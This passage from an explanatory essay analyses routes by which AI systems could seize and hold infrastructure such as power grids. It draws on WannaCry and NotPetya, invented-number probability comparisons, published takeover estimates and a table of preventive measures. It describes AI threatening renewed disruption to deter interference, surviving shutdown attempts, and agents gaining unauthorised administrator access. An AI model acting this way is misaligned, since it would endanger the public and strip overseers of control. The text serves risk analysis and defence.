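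An AI system could hold infrastructure by giving people reasons to leave it alone. It might persuade a few people in key positions, or threaten to disrupt a service again if anyone interfered. Making such a threat takes less skill than running a grid, because the system can disrupt a service without being able to operate it. The threat would have been weak in Ukraine, where crews restored the power within hours, and stronger against utilities that could not work by hand or find the intruder. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about whether AI systems could persuade people to act against their own interests on the scale this would require.

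Institutions may also hand over control voluntarily. A grid company that finds an agent cheaper and more reliable than its staff might let it balance supply and demand, then schedule repairs and order parts. This would be dependence rather than takeover, at least until the agent does something the company never authorised. By then the company may have dismissed the people who knew how to run the grid by hand. The most effective defence in Ukraine was a crew that could drive to a substation and close a breaker, and a company could lose that defence through ordinary cost-cutting.

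### Robots

Robots could eventually do the physical work. To end an AI system's dependence on people completely, they would have to run mines, power stations and processor factories, and build and repair other robots. That is an enormous task, and a system that could do nine tenths of it would still need people for the rest.

Holding a site for a few months would take far fewer robots, because they would need only power and occasional repairs, not an economy of their own. Armed robots could keep engineers out of a substation and so prevent them from closing the breakers by hand, as engineers did to restore power in Ukraine. The robot army in Davidson and colleagues' coup scenario would weaken people's ability to take infrastructure back long before AI could do without people altogether. But people could cut off the army's power or fight it with their own weapons.

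### How much access each route starts with

An AI system that already has permission to run a plant doesn't have to break into it. The routes to control differ greatly in how much of the work of gaining access someone has already done.

| Route | Access at the start | Main obstacle to lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Little for an outsider, a great deal for a head of state or an insider at a utility | Outsiders must get past the operators; powerful insiders usually want to keep control themselves |
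| Self-spreading program | Badly maintained computers and household devices | It has to enter industrial networks, learn to run the equipment and keep the staff out |
| Programming error | Whatever the faulty system already controls | Most errors make a system worse at its job, and staff notice |
| Learned goals | Whatever the model's users have given it, including data centres at AI companies | The owner can cut the power or withdraw permission |
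| Military training | Weapons, communications and tools for entering an enemy's networks | Soldiers control the supplies, and other forces can resist |

Worms start furthest from control of physical equipment. They may be the hardest programs to remove, but they last longest on machines that aren't connected to equipment such as turbines. A malicious outsider starts about as far away, but can choose targets and wait, as Volt Typhoon did.

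A power company that puts an agent in charge of its controllers has already let it past every barrier that stopped the attacker in Mexico. If a programming error or a learned goal misdirects the agent, its actions would also look normal, because the company would expect it to send commands to the equipment.

Data centres are a special case because AI systems already run inside them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a group of the company's research computers without needing to know how to operate physical equipment such as pumps or breakers. OpenAI could end the tests and lose only research time, but a utility can't switch off a city's electricity for a week to remove an intruder, because hospitals and waterworks need it. The infrastructure that is hardest for an AI system to operate may therefore be the most useful for it to control, because the owners would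 hesitate longest before shutting it down.

Military systems start with the most physical power, including weapons that could keep repair crews away. But they still need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which soldiers and contractors supply. An armed system that turned on its own side could probably hold a base or a power station for longer than any hacker has held a grid. To hold a whole country's infrastructure, it would have to command or defeat other forces.

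## Do the routes stay separate, and how likely is each?

Each route is named after its first cause, but most real disasters have more than one cause. Two worms that spread worldwide in 2017 involved a government's hacking tool, malicious attackers, human error and self-copying code. Neither worm used AI, so they show how causes combine but not what an AI system would do.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

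Both worms relied on EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. According to Fortune (2017), the NSA built the tool for its own use, but a group called the Shadow Brokers got hold of it and published it online. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March 2017, before the leak in April, but it acknowledged in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that many computers still lacked the fix in May. The company's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The leak was worse in one way, because anyone who downloads a program can copy it without limit.

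WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, puts the total at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) gives more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries.

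In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for the National Health Service (NHS). The worm locked devices at only 34 of them. Others shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late, and staff went back to pen and paper. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and NHS England estimated that the attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

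Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old researcher, stopped the WannaCry worm that evening. Before locking a computer, WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. Hutchins registered the address so that he could study the worm, and once the address answered, new copies stopped locking files. He used the word "accidentally" in the title of his own account of the day, according to Global News' *Marcus Hutchins, the 22-year-old IT expert who helped thwart ‘WannaCry’ by accident*. WannaCry had an off switch, which the Morris worm lacked, but it took luck to find it on the first day. In December the White House blamed North Korea and said that the attack had cost billions, according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017).

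NotPetya followed on 27 June. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes it as an attempt by Russian military intelligence to cripple Ukraine's infrastructure. The attackers hid it in accounting software that Ukrainian firms used to report their taxes. Like WannaCry, it demanded a ransom, but the attackers had kept no way to unlock the files. It could also spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole company.

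Foreign companies caught it through their Ukrainian offices. Microsoft (2017) detected it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries, including Russia. Eight large companies reported losses of about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced criminal charges in October 2020, it alleged that a hospital group in Pennsylvania had lost its most important computer systems for about a week (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*).

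Nobody knows exactly how many machines NotPetya infected. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reports that Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000, over 70% of them in Ukraine. But Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Maersk may have reinstalled some machines that the worm never infected, and Microsoft probably could not detect every infection.

| Cause | WannaCry | NotPetya |
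|---|---|---|
| State development | The NSA built the tool, and the US blames North Korea for the worm | The NSA built the tool, and the US blames Russia's military for the worm |
| Malice | The Shadow Brokers published the tool, and the attackers demanded ransoms | The attackers wanted to paralyse Ukraine |
| Error | Windows had a flaw, the NSA lost its tool, and owners left computers unrepaired | The same errors, and perhaps a misjudgement of how far the worm would travel |
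| Self-spreading | Copies reached at least 100 countries | Copies travelled from Ukrainian offices into global company networks |

The last case may not have been an error, because the attackers may not have cared how far NotPetya spread. The White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate", while Crosignani and colleagues write that it spread beyond its target inadvertently.

Turchin and Denkenberger's advice to concentrate prevention on the main contributor works poorly here, because the main contributor may not be where people can best intervene. A hospital in Yorkshire could do nothing about the attackers, who probably contributed most to WannaCry, but it could install a patch. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or outdated versions of Windows, and that properly managed firewalls would have protected even these organisations.

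An AI model could be leaked, as EternalBlue was. According to Constantin, Christiano said in November 2026 that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a company stopped using a model after finding signs that it had learned a harmful goal, but a thief stole the weights and ran the model anyway. If the model then escaped the thief's control and took over infrastructure, the takeover would have begun in training, but it would not have happened without the theft.

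### Two routes with invented numbers

To compare two routes, we can estimate how often each begins and how likely a system is to complete the remaining steps. Suppose that over ten years people make 20 serious attempts to build an AI system that would seize infrastructure, and errors in code or training leave 10,000 systems with a serious tendency to act against their owners' wishes. These figures, and those in the table, are invented.

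| Step | Deliberate design | Accident, if purpose is rare | Accident, if purpose is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the route begins | 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of purposeful behaviour | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of surviving attempts to stop it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of gaining and keeping control | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of at least one takeover | 0.5% | 0.05% | 4.9% |

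Each attempt at deliberate design has a 0.025% chance of success (1/2 × 1/20 × 1/100), so the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99975²⁰, or about 0.5%. Deliberate design is ten times as dangerous as accidents if accidents hardly ever produce purposeful behaviour, because a malicious builder gives the system its purpose, but accidents are ten times as dangerous if one in a hundred produces such behaviour, because there are so many more of them.

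The two routes are equally dangerous if about one accident in 1,000 leads to purposeful behaviour, so people who disagree about which route is worse may disagree only about this fraction. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the fraction is not tiny if "purposeful" only means that an agent works around obstacles. If it means that an agent keeps pursuing an aim after its task ends, nobody has documented a clear case, and the fraction could be far lower.

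The later steps also affect the comparison if their probabilities differ between the routes. A malicious builder could design a system to be hard to remove. If that made survival ten times as likely, the risk from deliberate design would rise to 4.9%, the same as the higher figure for accidents. But a faulty agent that a power company has put in charge of its equipment needs no break-in, so it might be much more likely than an outsider to complete the last step.

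Adding the probabilities of the routes together would count some takeovers twice, because a takeover can involve more than one route. If two routes each had a 3% chance of leading to a takeover, the sum would be 6%. But if half of each 3% came from cases involving both routes, such as a stolen model that already had a harmful goal, the total chance would be 4.5%.

### When multiplication understates a risk

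The best-known calculation of this kind concerns learned goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps:

- It becomes possible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
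- Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40%).
- The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Each of his percentages assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. This method is correct but easy to get wrong, because success at one step is evidence about the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that AI systems will be strong enough to pass each of three steps 80% of the time, and that otherwise they will pass each step only 5% of the time. The average chance of passing a step is 12.5%, and multiplying three averages gives 0.2%. But the true chance of passing all three is about 5.1% (0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.05³), roughly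 26 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the systems are strong, because strong systems pass all three steps about half the time.

Yudkowsky calls a related mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely feel certain enough to give a step a 99% probability, so dividing a story into more steps lowers their overall estimate. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%, even if several were almost sure to happen. A list of steps also tends to include only one way to complete each step. For example, a system that could not hide might still survive because its owners depended on it, and a system that failed once might try again.

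It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, because a vivid story told in two steps can leave out conditions it depends on, such as finding enough suitable processors. Breaking the story into more steps reveals those conditions, so the method is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a final probability.

### Published estimates

No published estimate gives a probability for each of the five routes, and none of the main ones is specifically about infrastructure. Most are about extinction or the permanent loss of human power.

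*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, then tried to persuade one another. Christiano's figures are personal judgements, one from his first lecture in Toronto and one from the podcast a week later.

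| Estimate | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | Will AI take over within three years if development continues as fast as possible? | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | Will AI take over within the next year? | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Survey of researchers, October 2023 | Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% (median) |
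| Same survey | Will human inability to control future advanced AI cause such an outcome? | 10% (median) |
| Tournament, June to October 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.38% (median superforecaster), 3% (median AI expert) |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Will misaligned, power-seeking AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? | About 5%, later more than 10% |

Christiano's two figures are compatible because the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down. On that assumption, he puts next year's risk at "significantly more than" 10% in Patel's transcript, and he expects much of the risk to come after the first year. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), and an even chance would require about 21% a year. According to Wells, he opened the lectures by calling the risk "high" and said that "an AI accident" was the most likely cause of death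 for most people in the room. That wording distinguishes accident from misuse, but he gave no figure for either.

The survey shows how much wording matters. The second question's median answer was twice as high as the first's, although it should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different groups of researchers answered the two questions, and mentioning a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine. The question about control comes closest to isolating accidents, but it would also cover a malicious builder whose system escaped.

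The survey, the tournament and Carlsmith's estimate all predate the advances and incidents of 2026. Superforecasters have since proved to be among those who most underestimated AI's progress. That is a reason to distrust their 0.38%, but not a decisive one, because they could have misjudged how fast AI would improve and still be right that people will keep it under control. The tournament question also covered only extinction, so the 0.38% excludes takeovers that leave people alive.

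Carlsmith's estimate comes closest to a probability for a single route. It covers systems that seek power because of how their designers built or trained them, but not people who use obedient AI to seize power. The AI Risk Repository separates intentional from unintentional risks but gives no probabilities.

Companies describe the likelihood in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk that its models would sabotage an organisation they worked in as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that people with limited resources would use its models to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore assesses some misuse separately from harm a model causes by itself, but these weapons have little to do with controlling infrastructure. The sabotage category covers models that persistently pursue dangerous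 goals and models that make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, so its rating combines the risks from learned goals and ordinary errors.

That rating depended on how people used the models at the time. Anthropic wrote that harmful sabotage would become "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior staff do. It based the rating mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which it did not believe had dangerous, coherent goals. Anthropic gave the rating five months before it discovered its models' break-ins, and before it released several more capable models.

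### Prevention when the ranking is uncertain

These estimates are too rough for a government to use in deciding which route to prepare for. But halving the chance that a system gains and keeps control would roughly halve every risk in the invented comparison. Measures that act on these later steps are therefore worthwhile even if people can't agree on which route is the most dangerous.

When Microsoft learned that the NotPetya worm had infected a supplier's device in Ukraine, it disconnected the whole country from its network within seconds, although this put its end-of-year accounting at risk (ITPro, *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*). Microsoft didn't need to know who had written the worm, or why, to do this. NotPetya also disabled Maersk's computers for days, but staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand.

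| Measure | Routes it helps against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ability to disconnect systems and run them by hand | All five | Costs money, and some services cannot run by hand for long |
| Repair known flaws and manage firewalls | Any route in which the system has to break in | Does little about an agent that already has permission |
| Give each agent only the access it needs | Programming errors, learned goals, military training and corrupted systems | Some jobs require dangerous access |
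| Protect weights and hacking tools from theft | Deliberate design, worms, and stolen models with harmful goals | Comes too late for open-weight models |
| Make building a malevolent AI a crime | Deliberate design | Will not stop a hostile state or a suicidal cult |
| Quarantine customers whose devices spread copies | Worms | Requires internet providers to notice the traffic |
| Inspect samples of what the reward code receives | Programming errors | Can miss rare errors |
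| Train models on more varied situations | Learned goals | Developers cannot yet reliably check the result |
| Require a person's permission for each attack | Military training | An enemy can jam the radio link |

The shared measures often fail because nobody carries them out. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, warned trusts to patch their systems in March and April 2017, before the WannaCry attack. It had inspected 88 trusts by then and none had passed, but it had no power to make them act. AI does not change this problem much, except that a faster attacker leaves less time to fix the systems.

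Protecting models from theft may also help indirectly against learned goals. Christiano argues that a company that sees its model going wrong will hesitate to slow down if a rival could steal the model and carry on. He therefore wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

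Measures against a single route matter most where the measures shared across routes are weak. A power company can let an agent read its sensors without letting it open a breaker. But an AI company that uses agents to build its next model has to let them work on the training code, and perhaps close to the weights, so a firewall around the company's network would not restrain them. Checking the reward code and testing what the model has learned matter more there than almost anywhere else.
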